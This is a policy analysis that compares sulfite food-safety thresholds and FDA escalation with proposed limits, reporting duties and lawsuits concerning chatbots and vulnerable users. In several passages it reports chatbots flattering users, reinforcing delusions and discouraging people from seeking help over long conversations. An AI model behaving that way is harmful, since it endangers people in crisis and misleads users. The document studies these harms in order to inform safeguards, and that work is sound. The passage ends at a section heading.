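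In the United States, a food maker must declare sulfites on the label if the finished food contains at least 10 parts per million (ppm), or 10 milligrams per kilogram. This threshold reflects the limits of a laboratory test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sulfites in standardized food* (2001) defines 10 ppm as the "detectable amount" and names the test, the Monier-Williams method. An analyst boils the food in acid, traps the sulfur dioxide that comes off and measures how much acid the gas forms. Very low readings are unreliable, partly because garlic, cabbage and some other foods also release sulfur compounds. FDA could have lowered the threshold if it had a better test, even without new evidence about patients.

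FDA based its recall threshold on patients. According to FARRP, a food allergy research programme at the University of Nebraska, the agency used the results of challenge tests on sensitive people with asthma. When it finds undeclared sulfites, it estimates the dose a heavy eater of that food would get on one occasion:

dose (mg) = concentration (ppm) × large serving (kg)

The large serving is the 95th percentile, which only one eater in twenty exceeds. A dose of 10 mg or more puts the recall in Class I, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Doses from 3.7 to 9.9 mg fall in Class II, and smaller ones in Class III. A food with 100 ppm would therefore be in Class I if a large serving weighed 100 grams, but in Class III if it weighed 30 grams. FDA's review of sulfite recalls from 1996 to 1999 counted 59, covering 93 products, 50 of them in Class I.

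The third limit is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. A joint expert committee of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization set it at 0.7 mg per kilogram of body weight. Vavasour (1999), in *Sulfur dioxide and sulfites (addendum)*, explains the calculation. Rats that ate the equivalent of 70 mg of sulfur dioxide per kilogram each day showed no ill effects, while higher doses irritated their stomachs. The committee divided 70 by a safety factor of 100, which by convention allows tenfold for differences between animals and humans and tenfold for differences among humans.

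| Threshold | What it marks | Amount for a 60 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ppm in food | What the official test can reliably detect | 2 mg in a 200 g serving |
| 10 mg on one occasion | A dose that could seriously harm a sensitive person | 10 mg |
| 0.7 mg per kg per day | A safe daily intake for the general population | 42 mg |

The ADI for this adult is more than four times the dose that puts a recall in the most serious class, so a person could stay within the ADI for the day and still eat a dangerous amount in one meal. A 100-gram serving of food with 1,000 ppm, a level that some peeled potatoes reached, would contain 100 mg before any losses in cooking, which is ten times the recall dose and more than twice the ADI. Less than six grams (about a teaspoon) of the salsa that sent six people to an emergency department would have supplied 10 mg.

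The tenfold allowance for human differences doesn't solve this, because it assumes that sensitive people suffer the same effect as everyone else at a somewhat lower dose. Sulfites irritated the rats' stomachs but made it hard for people with asthma to breathe. The committee concluded that the two problems appeared unrelated and assessed them separately. It kept the ADI for general toxicity and recommended labels and alternative preservation methods to protect people who could not tolerate sulfites.

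### Reactions below the recall dose

Some people react to much less than 10 mg. Vavasour describes a woman whose face and lips swelled after she drank lemonade containing 1 mg of sodium metabisulfite (about 0.7 mg of sulfur dioxide). In a capsule, the same reaction took 50 mg. A man with severe asthma died after a few sips of white wine containing 92 ppm. If he drank 50 millilitres, he swallowed about 4.6 mg, which would fall in Class II.

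Another man broke out in an itchy rash after drinking 100 millilitres of a beer with 3 to 4 mg of sulfite per litre. His dose was at most about 0.4 mg, and the beer was well under the 10 ppm threshold. Something else in the beer may have contributed, but he had the same symptoms after taking 10 mg of sodium metabisulfite.

If a regulator tried to protect such people by dividing the woman's 0.7 mg by a safety factor of ten, the limit would be 0.07 mg on one occasion, or 0.35 ppm in a 200-gram serving. That is far below what the official test can detect, so neither food makers nor inspectors could use the test to check whether a product met the limit.

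The amount of sulfite also predicts reactions poorly. Researchers gave various sulfite-treated foods to eight people with asthma who had confirmed sulfite sensitivity. Four reacted to lettuce, and three of those also reacted to at least one other food, such as dried apricots or shrimp. The other four reacted to none of the foods. The likelihood of a reaction did not depend on how much sulfite the person ate. One possible reason is that the sulfite in lettuce is mostly free, whereas in many other foods much of it binds to other substances, a difference that a limit in milligrams does not account for.

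### Europe reconsiders the ADI

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, has reviewed sulfites twice in the past decade. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the re-evaluation sulfur dioxide (E 220)* (2016) kept the acceptable daily intake (ADI) at 0.7 mg per kilogram of body weight but made it temporary, because the evidence was old and incomplete. High consumers in every age group were already exceeding it. EFSA asked for new studies, which it expected could take five years. It noted that the smallest dose that caused a reaction varied from person to person, and recommended that labels state the amount of sulfite.

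*Follow-up of the re-evaluation of sulfur dioxide (E 220)* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies submitted no new toxicity data to fill the gaps, and that the panel withdrew the acceptable daily intake (ADI). The panel instead calculated a margin of exposure, which is the dose that begins to affect animals divided by the dose people consume, so a larger margin is safer.

The panel used an animal dose of 38 mg per kilogram, from a study in which sulfites slowed rats' brain responses to visual signals. The default margin is 100, but evidence on this kind of effect suggested that people vary less than the default allows for, so the panel lowered the margin to 40. It then doubled that to 80 because the rat study was short.

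A margin of 80 implies a daily limit of 38 ÷ 80, or about 0.48 mg per kilogram. That is 28.5 mg for a 60 kg adult, about a third less than the old ADI. Adults who ate the most sulfites consumed up to 1.17 mg per kilogram, which left a margin of only 32. The panel thought its consumption estimates were probably too high, but still concluded that they raised a safety concern.

A separate European assessment of sulfur dioxide as a biocide, a product for killing harmful organisms, reached a stricter result. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, compared the two and explains that the biocide assessment relied on harm to developing young, starting from 20 mg per kilogram and dividing by 100. For the same adult, this gives 12 mg a day.

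The limit for one person could therefore be 42, 28.5 or 12 mg a day, depending on which animal study the toxicologists chose. Even the lowest of these limits is above the recall dose. Better evidence about the general population did not produce a safe level for people with asthma, because none of these calculations was designed to find one.

### What counts as a dose of a chatbot

Developers can easily measure some kinds of exposure to a chatbot, but no one has established how much is safe, either for most people or for those prone to psychosis or suicidal crisis. The heaviest users fared worst in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but participants chose how long to talk, so the results can't establish a safe limit for most people. Challenge tests would establish one for the more vulnerable group, but nobody can ethically run them because they would deliberately expose these people to possible harm.

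Minutes per day is the simplest measure, and any developer with user accounts can record it. But two hours of help with chemistry homework counts the same as two hours of encouragement to stop taking medication. The total may also include time when the app is open but not in use, and people exchange more words per minute when they speak than when they type.

Counting the messages in one conversation is better for some purposes, because a chatbot bases each reply on what came before. Months of use may matter more for slow harms such as dependence, but they are harder to track because people change accounts and use several products. A developer could also score the emotional intensity of the user's messages or the sycophancy of the replies. These scores are closer to the suspected cause, but they depend on judgements that trained reviewers often disagree about.

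A dose of sulfites is their concentration in a food multiplied by the amount eaten. A comparable figure for a chatbot would be the number of replies multiplied by the share that are harmful. Suppose one user receives 400 replies in a month, 1 percent of which reinforce a false belief, and another receives 40, half of which do. The first user has received 4 harmful replies and the second 20. A limit on messages would restrict the first user long before it affected the second.

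Even this figure weights every harmful reply equally, although the same reply may have little effect on a well-rested user and a large effect on one who has been awake for three nights. If the chatbot carries earlier conversations into new ones, closing the window also does not reset the user's exposure to zero.

### Why long conversations need their own limit

Both OpenAI's account and the tests with simulated patients suggest that chatbots become less safe as a conversation grows longer. A likely reason is that the conversation influences the model alongside its training. After two hundred messages in which the chatbot has treated a theory as a great discovery, the most natural continuation is to keep agreeing. Developers also find it easier to train and test models on short exchanges.

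In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a test of long conversations. The conversations were based on real situations and chosen because they were the most likely to make a model fail. OpenAI also reported that when users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, an October version of GPT-5 stayed more reliable than earlier models as the conversations lengthened.

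The announcement does not define the unit for its 95 percent figure. If the unit is a whole conversation, about one in twenty of these difficult conversations still contained a failure. If it is a single reply, and failures are independent, a conversation of 50 replies has an 8 percent chance of containing no failures. The test was harder than ordinary use, so neither figure is the failure rate for typical users. The chart also covers requests for instructions, which are easier to recognise than a delusion that grows gradually.

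Failure rates by length could give developers a basis for a limit, much as challenge tests gave FDA a basis for its recall dose. Imagine a model that fails in 0.1 percent of replies up to the fiftieth and in 1 percent after that. A conversation of 100 replies would contain 0.55 failures on average:

(50 × 0.001) + (50 × 0.01) = 0.55

Two separate conversations of 50 replies each would contain only 0.10 failures, less than a fifth as many as one conversation of 100 replies. But this works only if the second conversation starts afresh. If the model remembers the first, the failure rate may resume at the level it had reached by the end of that conversation.

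### Break reminders and time limits

Legislators have mostly set exposure thresholds in hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a clear notice "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions". The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, but the user may then continue. A child who stops after two hours and fifty minutes may never see the reminder. The rule also doesn't cover adults, or children whose age the operator doesn't know.

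California has already replaced this rule with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits users under 18 to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Operators must also switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

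Only a parent can raise or lower these default limits. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the limits stay in place. Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16. The daily limit covers all the chatbots one operator controls, so a child could spend two hours with one company's product and two more with another's. The law's definitions do not cover what ends a session, so it is unclear whether a five-minute pause restarts the hour.

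The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its new limits don't begin until July 1. The section that deletes the three-hour reminder has no separate start date, so California's old rule appears to lapse six months before the new limits begin.

Washington State's law, HB 2225, also takes effect in January 2027, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours afterward, operators must tell users they are talking to a machine (Mayer Brown, 2026). For minors, the interval is one hour. These notices correct the mistaken belief that the chatbot is human, but someone who knows it is a machine can still depend on it.

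China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), users who show signs of excessive dependence get a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. Minors get a separate mode with time limits, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China had long restricted minors' time on video games but had not previously applied those anti-addiction methods to AI.

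| Rule | Users covered | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Reminder to take a break |
| California, Adam's Law | Under 18 | 1 hour per session, 2 hours per day | Use stops unless a parent has changed the setting |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Everyone, with a shorter interval for minors | Every 3 hours, or every hour for minors | Notice that the chatbot is not human |
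| China | Users showing signs of excessive dependence | Every 2 consecutive hours | Reminder of time spent |

The limits are one, two or three hours, depending on the rule, which suggests that legislators chose convenient numbers rather than doses known to be harmful. Like the 10 ppm line, these limits can be measured reliably, but they weren't based on tests on the people at risk, as the recall dose was.

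China also bases its threshold on user numbers, requiring a provider to carry out a safety assessment when its service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A threshold of this kind makes statistical sense for rare harms, which are unlikely to appear among a few hundred people.

### Age as a threshold

An age threshold applies to the person instead of the exposure. Its advantage is that everyone has an age, even if the operator doesn't know it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes how California expects operators to find out. Phone operating systems will collect a user's age at account setup and tell apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. On the web, where this signal may be missing, regulations due by the end of 2026 would allow methods such as facial analysis or government identification but, as proposed, would not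 accept a user's own statement of age.

An operator that doesn't want to check ages can apply the children's protections to everyone. Adults would then also be limited to two hours a day unless the operator had actual knowledge that they were not children. This avoids collecting identity documents, but restricts many people to protect a smaller number of children.

Being under 18 is a rough guide to vulnerability. Many people first become psychotic in their late teens or twenties, so the default limits end at 18, when that risk is high. Allan Brooks was an adult when he spent about 300 hours in a delusional conversation. A two-hour daily limit would have spread those hours over five months, giving his family and friends far more time to notice.

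Adam's Law also has a weakness in how it defines harm. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess several kinds of harm to them. Psychological or emotional harm counts only if it would be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so an operator could argue that this part of the assessment excludes replies that would harm only an unusually vulnerable child. As with the ADI, the standard would then describe an ordinary person rather than the person at risk. Physical harm, which would include suicide, has no such qualification.

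### Risk scores that change the response

Some thresholds depend on what the user writes. A classifier can score each message or conversation for signs of danger, and the system responds differently once the score passes a set point. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Adam's Law requires a stronger response when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, but lets the operator decide what score, if any, meets that description.

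The right cut-off depends on what happens next. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they are not. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that helping someone in danger is worth 50 units. Moving a novelist to a more cautious model by mistake might do 1 unit of harm, so the system should switch models whenever the probability that the user is in danger exceeds about 2 percent. Wrongly alerting a teenager's parents might do 20 units of harm, which raises the cut-off to about 29 percent. The units are invented, but they show why using one cut-off for every response is a mistake. Because most alarms for rare conditions are false, a developer should start with a gentle response that does little harm if the alarm is wrong, and require more evidence for anything intrusive.

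Developers can also set thresholds for the model before release. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. OpenAI did not announce a minimum score for release, and Adam's Law does not set one either. Without a minimum, a developer can test a model and release it whatever its score.

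### Is any amount safe in a crisis?

One argument against time limits is that harm depends on what the chatbot writes and on the state of the person reading it. A single bad answer may be enough to harm someone who is about to attempt suicide, while a two-hour conversation that persuades someone to call a friend could save a life. The sulfite cases support part of this argument, since one man died after a few sips of wine and the form of the sulfite sometimes mattered more than the amount.

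Time limits can also do harm. A teenager might reach the one-hour limit while describing a suicide plan. Adam's Law requires a crisis protocol with a clear referral to a suicide hotline or similar service, but the section on time limits makes no exception for a conversation already in progress.

New York has gone further with rules on content. Its law of October 28, 2026, bans certain "unsafe" chatbot behaviour toward children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Washington's law similarly requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with the chatbot, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Adam's Law combines time limits with content rules. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing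 romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

Content rules address the suspected cause more directly, but they are harder to enforce. An inspector can see from a log that a child spent three hours in one session, but whether praise was excessive is a matter of opinion. Companies also object to detailed instructions about design. According to a California Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended its "overly prescriptive" obligations, and another group complained of disproportionate costs for startups. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

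The best argument for a crude threshold is that it protects people nobody has identified. A content detector has to recognise the danger, and it may miss a user whose delusions sound cheerful and coherent. A time limit stops that user too. It also interrupts sleepless nights, which can worsen mania whatever the conversation is about. The 10 ppm threshold was useful in a similar way. Although it was not a safe dose for everyone, it gave inspectors something they could prove before they worked out how dangerous a particular food was.

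A time limit does harm when people mistake it for a safe dose. A parent may reasonably assume that two hours a day is harmless because the state chose that number, though no study has shown this for a child in crisis. Time limits would be more useful as a prompt for closer attention than as the only protection. After an hour of emotional conversation, for example, a developer could lower the risk score at which it moves the user to a safer model, and make sure the user can still reach human help after the chatbot stops.

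Legislators could also treat their thresholds as provisional, as EFSA did with the ADI for sulfites in 2016. California could require operators to submit failure rates by conversation length, then use them to raise, lower or replace the two-hour limit. EFSA's experience suggests adding a penalty for operators that fail to submit the data, since companies had six years to supply toxicity data on sulfites and supplied none that filled the gaps.

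## How reports lead to action

A threshold protects people only if someone who learns that a product has crossed it tells a person able to respond. Escalation means passing a report to someone with the power and duty to investigate or act. The FDA called sulfites safe in a 1982 proposal and banned their use on raw produce about four years later, in 1986, although it had contrary reports and the legal power to act for most of that time.

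### From the proposal to the ban

| Date | Step | Who acted | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Proposal to affirm GRAS status; contrary reports follow | FDA; consumers and doctors | |
| 1983 to April 1984 | Advice to travellers, doctors and state health agencies | FDA | About a year |
| Autumn 1984 | Expert panel's tentative recommendations | FASEB | About six months |
| February 1985 | Panel's final report | FASEB | A few months |
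| March 27, 1985 | Congressional hearing | House subcommittee | One to two months |
| August 1985 | Proposal to end use on raw produce | FDA | Between four and five months |
| July 9, 1986 | Final rule | FDA | 11 months |
| August 8, 1986 | Ban takes effect | Restaurants and shops | 30 days |

Doubts about the proposal became public quickly. By November 6, 1982, Science News was running the headline "Sulfite Additives' Safety Is Challenged". Consumers and doctors wrote to FDA, but only the agency could change the status of sulfites nationally.

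FDA's early measures left most of the work to others. In *Sulfites: Preservatives that can go wrong*, Hecht and Willis (1983) reported that the agency was advising people who were served sulfite-treated food on interstate journeys, and asking doctors to confirm suspected reactions. The following April, a New Zealand newspaper carried a report from Washington that FDA had recently also recommended that state health agencies require restaurants to tell customers when they used sulfites (The Press, *Warning on sulphites*, 1984). States could ignore this recommendation, and restaurants in those that did could keep treating lettuce with sulfites without telling customers.

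Meanwhile the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), the consumer group that wanted sulfites out of all food, was also collecting cases. Its co-founder Michael Jacobson recalled in HuffPost that after CSPI publicised the problem, it heard from many people who had had asthma attacks after a restaurant salad or a glass of wine. More than a dozen others wrote that relatives had died. CSPI petitioned FDA for a ban. Under its own rules, FDA must answer such a petition within 180 days, but it can answer that it has not yet decided. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a story on sulfites and later repeated it.

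Congress could make FDA's commissioner explain himself in public, even though it could not easily change the status of one preservative. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held its hearing on sulfites on March 27, 1985. According to Jacobson, the parents of a young girl testified that she had died minutes after eating a salad with sulfite-treated ingredients. Commissioner Frank Young then acknowledged that FDA had published its 1982 proposal without updating its review of the scientific literature. Stevenson and Simon had published their capsule tests in 1981, so a new literature search could have alerted the agency before it received any comments.

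Jacobson writes that FDA "did nothing" until that hearing, which isn't quite right. The agency had already issued its advice and hired its panel, which delivered its final report the month before. But he is right that nothing FDA had done by then stopped a restaurant from using sulfites. He also says that the ban took another five years, but the one on raw produce took about 16 months. Five years fits only the 1990 potato rule, which a court then struck down.

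Accounts differ on what finally made FDA act. Papazian, writing in FDA's own magazine, says that it acted on the panel's report. CSPI credits its own pressure, the hearing and media attention. Both the report and the hearing came before the August proposal, so the order of events doesn't show which one prompted it. FDA probably needed both. The report gave it scientific grounds that it could defend in court, and the hearing made further delay embarrassing.

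After August 1985 the pace depended mostly on procedure. An agency must publish a proposal, take comments and answer them before it can make a binding rule. FDA's separate rule on sulfites in prescription drugs took even longer, though it only added a warning for doctors. FDA proposed it on November 19, 1985, received 208 comments, most of them favourable, and issued it on December 5, 1986, effective 180 days later (Federal Register (1986)). A year or so of rulemaking is hard to avoid. There was more room to shorten the two years or more between the first contrary reports and the panel's final report.

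Others acted before FDA did. California health officials had already taken action similar to FDA's ban, according to the Los Angeles Times. Oregon's legislature prohibited restaurants from using sulfites in fresh food after finding that they "may have already caused the death of one Oregonian" (Oregon Revised Statutes' *Policy and prohibitions on sulfite use*). A single possible death is a very low threshold for a ban, and the legislature also found that diners could not readily detect the preservative. The National Restaurant Association had urged its members to stop using sulfites "quite some time" before July 1986, and had itself asked FDA for a ban. A restaurant that stopped voluntarily risked serving lettuce that looked worse than its competitors', so careful restaurants benefited from a rule that applied to everyone.

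### The panel's finding

FASEB's panel concluded that sulfites posed no hazard to most people at the levels then in use, but a hazard of unpredictable severity to those who were sensitive. The 1982 proposal had reached a single conclusion for the whole public. The panel's separate conclusions allowed FDA to leave the preservatives in most foods and still act on the danger to a minority.

The word "unpredictable" mattered for setting dose limits. According to FDA's drug rule, patients had reacted differently to the same dose on different occasions. This is a reason to doubt that reactions grew steadily worse with the dose, so an agency that set a limit could not count on reactions just above it being mild.

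The panel at first favoured only stronger labels, but recommended restrictions after critics called labels alone inadequate. By then, FDA had reported four deaths in a year that sulfites may have caused, and was still investigating 50 other severe reactions (Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges FDA to Curb Use of Sulfiting Additives*).

A similar panel on chatbots could report separately on ordinary users and on people prone to psychosis, even if there were much less evidence on the second group. FDA could hire FASEB because FDA was already responsible for sulfites, but no US agency has the same responsibility for a general-purpose chatbot.

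### What the law makes AI developers report

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that she had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother described months of such conversations in a New York Times essay in August 2025. The table below lists the main reporting duties and whether a death like hers would trigger them if it occurred where the law applied.

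| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from | One suicide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury from loss of control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | January 1, 2026 | No |
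| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health or certain other harms linked to a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death | National market surveillance authority | August 2, 2026 in the original Act; amendments agreed in 2026 postpone most high-risk duties to December 2027 | Rarely, because most chatbots are not "high-risk" |
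| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 10 days for a death under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025 | Yes, if the model probably contributed |
| US medical device reporting | Information reasonably suggesting that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Already in force | Only if the chatbot is a medical device |

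The two American AI laws deal with disasters. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Fifty-one suicides over a year, each after a separate conversation, would probably not qualify, since each would be its own incident. A loss of control counts if it causes even one death, but a chatbot that discourages someone from seeking help is not out of control in the ordinary sense. A developer could therefore be required to report a death under European law but not under the law of California, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters.

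The European duty depends on the developer's view of the cause. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to conclude that its model probably contributed to a death. Device law handles this better. It requires a report when a product "may have caused or contributed" to the harm, so the company doesn't have to decide what is likely. Under FDA's regulations, a report is also not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. Legislators could copy both provisions into a law on chatbots almost word for word.

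Most new state laws take a different approach. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report prepared for Virginia's legislative commission on technology, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced this year in more than 30 states. Sixteen had become law by the end of July, and ten of those include specific provisions for minors, partly because a White House order discouraging state AI laws exempted child safety. JCOTS still finds that commercial chatbots lack incident reporting and independent safety testing. It also advises against separate rules for products sold as companions, because people form attachments to general-purpose chatbots too. A reporting duty limited to companion apps could have missed Rottenberg's death, since she was using ChatGPT.

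### Lawsuits, attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Without such a duty, bereaved parents have done much of the escalating. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with role-playing chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle.

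Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after he died. OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks later. In its November answer to the lawsuit, it denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. By that month, the company faced five wrongful-death suits, according to JCOTS. California passed the law named after Adam just over a year after his parents sued, while the FDA took much longer to move from its first contrary reports to a ban.

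In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over its internal documents, an advantage FDA's complaint files never had. But a family must first find the transcript and a lawyer willing to take the case. Garcia's settlement also ended her case before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. A settlement can compensate a family but leave regulators without a finding they can use in later cases.

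State attorneys general can act without a bereaved client. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general brought what Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* calls the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider. The state alleged, among other things, that some of the provider's chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. A practical advantage of this charge is that the state can try to prove what the chatbot presented itself as, without proving that it made anyone ill.

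In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths connected with its chatbot. They had unusual influence because the company needed both to accept its restructuring plan. That December, dozens of attorneys general asked AI companies to handle mental health incidents as they handle cybersecurity incidents, by publishing timelines for detecting and responding to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and notifying users who had been exposed to them. This is close to the escalation duty that the statutes lack, but the requests weren't legally binding.

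On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer, but these studies usually end in a report, which can take years. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's findings in September 2024.

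### Triggers inside the companies

Developers have also published their own triggers, mostly for other dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out which capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement require stronger safeguards. It addresses "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's equivalent policy likewise concentrates on weapons and on AI that accelerates AI research, so a developer could comply fully with such a framework even if several of its users died.

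Separate triggers determine when a single conversation should lead to calling the police or alerting parents. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. These rules govern what happens to the user, but they do not require anyone to consider changing the model after a death.

OpenAI can act quickly when it accepts that a model is at fault, as it did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Brooks's letters described a much more serious effect of the same tendency, but did not prompt similarly quick action.

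### A worked escalation ladder

No developer or regulator uses the following hypothetical ladder, although two of its deadlines come from the laws above. It gives each trigger one owner because, when several teams may handle a report, it is easy for all of them to ignore it.

| Trigger | Owner | Deadline | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credible death | A named safety officer | 24 hours | Preserve the transcript, the model version and its settings |
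| | | 10 days | Notify an outside authority |
| | | 30 days | Write a finding on what the model did and whether safeguards worked |
| A cluster | Head of safety | 72 hours | Apply the mildest reversible safeguard that could help |
| | | 60 days | Obtain a report from outside experts, with a separate conclusion for vulnerable users |
| A confirmed mechanism | Chief executive | 7 days | Decide whether to correct, restrict or withdraw the model, and publish the reasons |

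A user's suicide can't be a trigger by itself. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at the world average rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 1,400 would die every week even if the chatbot played no part. A death would count as credible if a relative, doctor or coroner confirmed it and the transcript showed that the person had discussed suicide or delusional beliefs with the system in the preceding weeks. Nobody would have to prove at this stage that the chatbot caused the death. Rottenberg's death would qualify once her family came forward. Brooks survived, so the bottom rung should also include serious psychological harm that a transcript supports.

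A cluster also needs a definition, or whoever is responsible for responding can always decide to wait for one more case. Suppose a developer normally receives two credible reports a quarter. If reports arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seven or more in one quarter is about 0.5 percent, so seven would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if a television story triples the share of families who report, the expected number rises to six a quarter, and the chance of seven or more rises to about 39 percent, even though the product has harmed no more people than before.

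Comparing the cases with one another avoids much of this problem. If two equally dangerous versions of a model each handled half of all conversations, with similar users, the chance that all seven reports would concern version A would be (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Publicity would produce this pattern only if it made the families of version A's users more likely to come forward than those of version B's users. The same comparison works for a memory feature or a voice mode. The developer should choose which features to compare before looking at the cases, to avoid picking out a chance pattern.

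Testers confirm a mechanism when they can reproduce the harmful behaviour and stop it by changing one thing. For example, they might find that the preserved version begins to discourage users from seeking help after 150 messages, but not when memory is switched off. This would show what the model does, but not that it caused a particular death. FDA acted on comparable evidence in its drug rule. It knew of no reactions to sulfites in oral prescription drugs, but patients in challenge tests had reacted to sulfite capsules, so it required the warning on oral drugs as well.

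### Acting before the reports are verified

One objection to this ladder is that unverified reports trigger its lower rungs, so whoever attracts the most publicity will set policy. The sulfite record offers some support. FDA's drug staff had received 14 reports of reactions to sulfites in medicines and confirmed only one, according to Pink Sheet's *SULFITE EVIDENCE OF CAUSAL LINK TO SERIOUS ADVERSE REACTIONS*. Jacobson extrapolated from a little over a dozen bereaved families to the belief that sulfites had "probably caused hundreds or thousands of deaths", though CSPI counts at least twelve identifiable deaths in the 1980s. Complaints about aspartame also rose amid heavy publicity, and investigators found no widespread serious harm.

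But delay can also harm people. FDA knew of four possible deaths in the year before the panel's final report, and the ban took effect about 18 months after it. At that rate, six more people would have died in those 18 months. If raw produce accounted for half of those deaths, as CSPI said it did for the confirmed ones, an immediate ban might have saved three lives. The true number could be lower, because restaurants were already giving up sulfites, or higher, because many deaths were never reported to FDA. If the ban had been a mistake, restaurants would have lost some lettuce to browning or paid for citric acid, which could replace sulfites.

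FDA treated medicines differently. Sulfites keep some life-saving drugs potent, and FDA knew of no generally suitable substitute, so it refused CSPI's request for a complete ban and proposed a warning instead. FDA was equally unsure about individual reports in both cases, but it chose a weaker measure for drugs because a mistaken ban would have done far more harm.

JCOTS applies similar reasoning to chatbots, weighing the harm of doing nothing against the risk of untested laws. It argues that with social media, companies' voluntary commitments achieved little and a lack of public data delayed better rules. The analogy is reasonable, but legislators who act without data can also choose the wrong rule and then defend it. The ladder addresses this risk by starting with small steps, such as preserving a transcript, which is worthwhile even if the report proves false.

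Developers can still misjudge which safeguards are mild. Rottenberg had told no one else what she told ChatGPT, and someone in her position might stop telling anyone if it ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide, cautious as that looks. A safeguard that the head of safety applies within 72 hours should therefore expire after 90 days unless the outside experts recommend keeping it. The expiry would also limit the cluster's effect on policy to three months if publicity alone produced it.

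## Warnings and labels

Once a report reaches someone with the power to act, a warning is usually the easiest step. It leaves the product available to people who tolerate it, and it is cheap. The FDA estimated in 1986 that adding a sulfite warning to about 1,100 prescription drugs would cost manufacturers $60 per drug, or $66,000 in total. But a warning protects people only if they, or someone looking after them, read it and change what they do.

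### What the sulfite labels say

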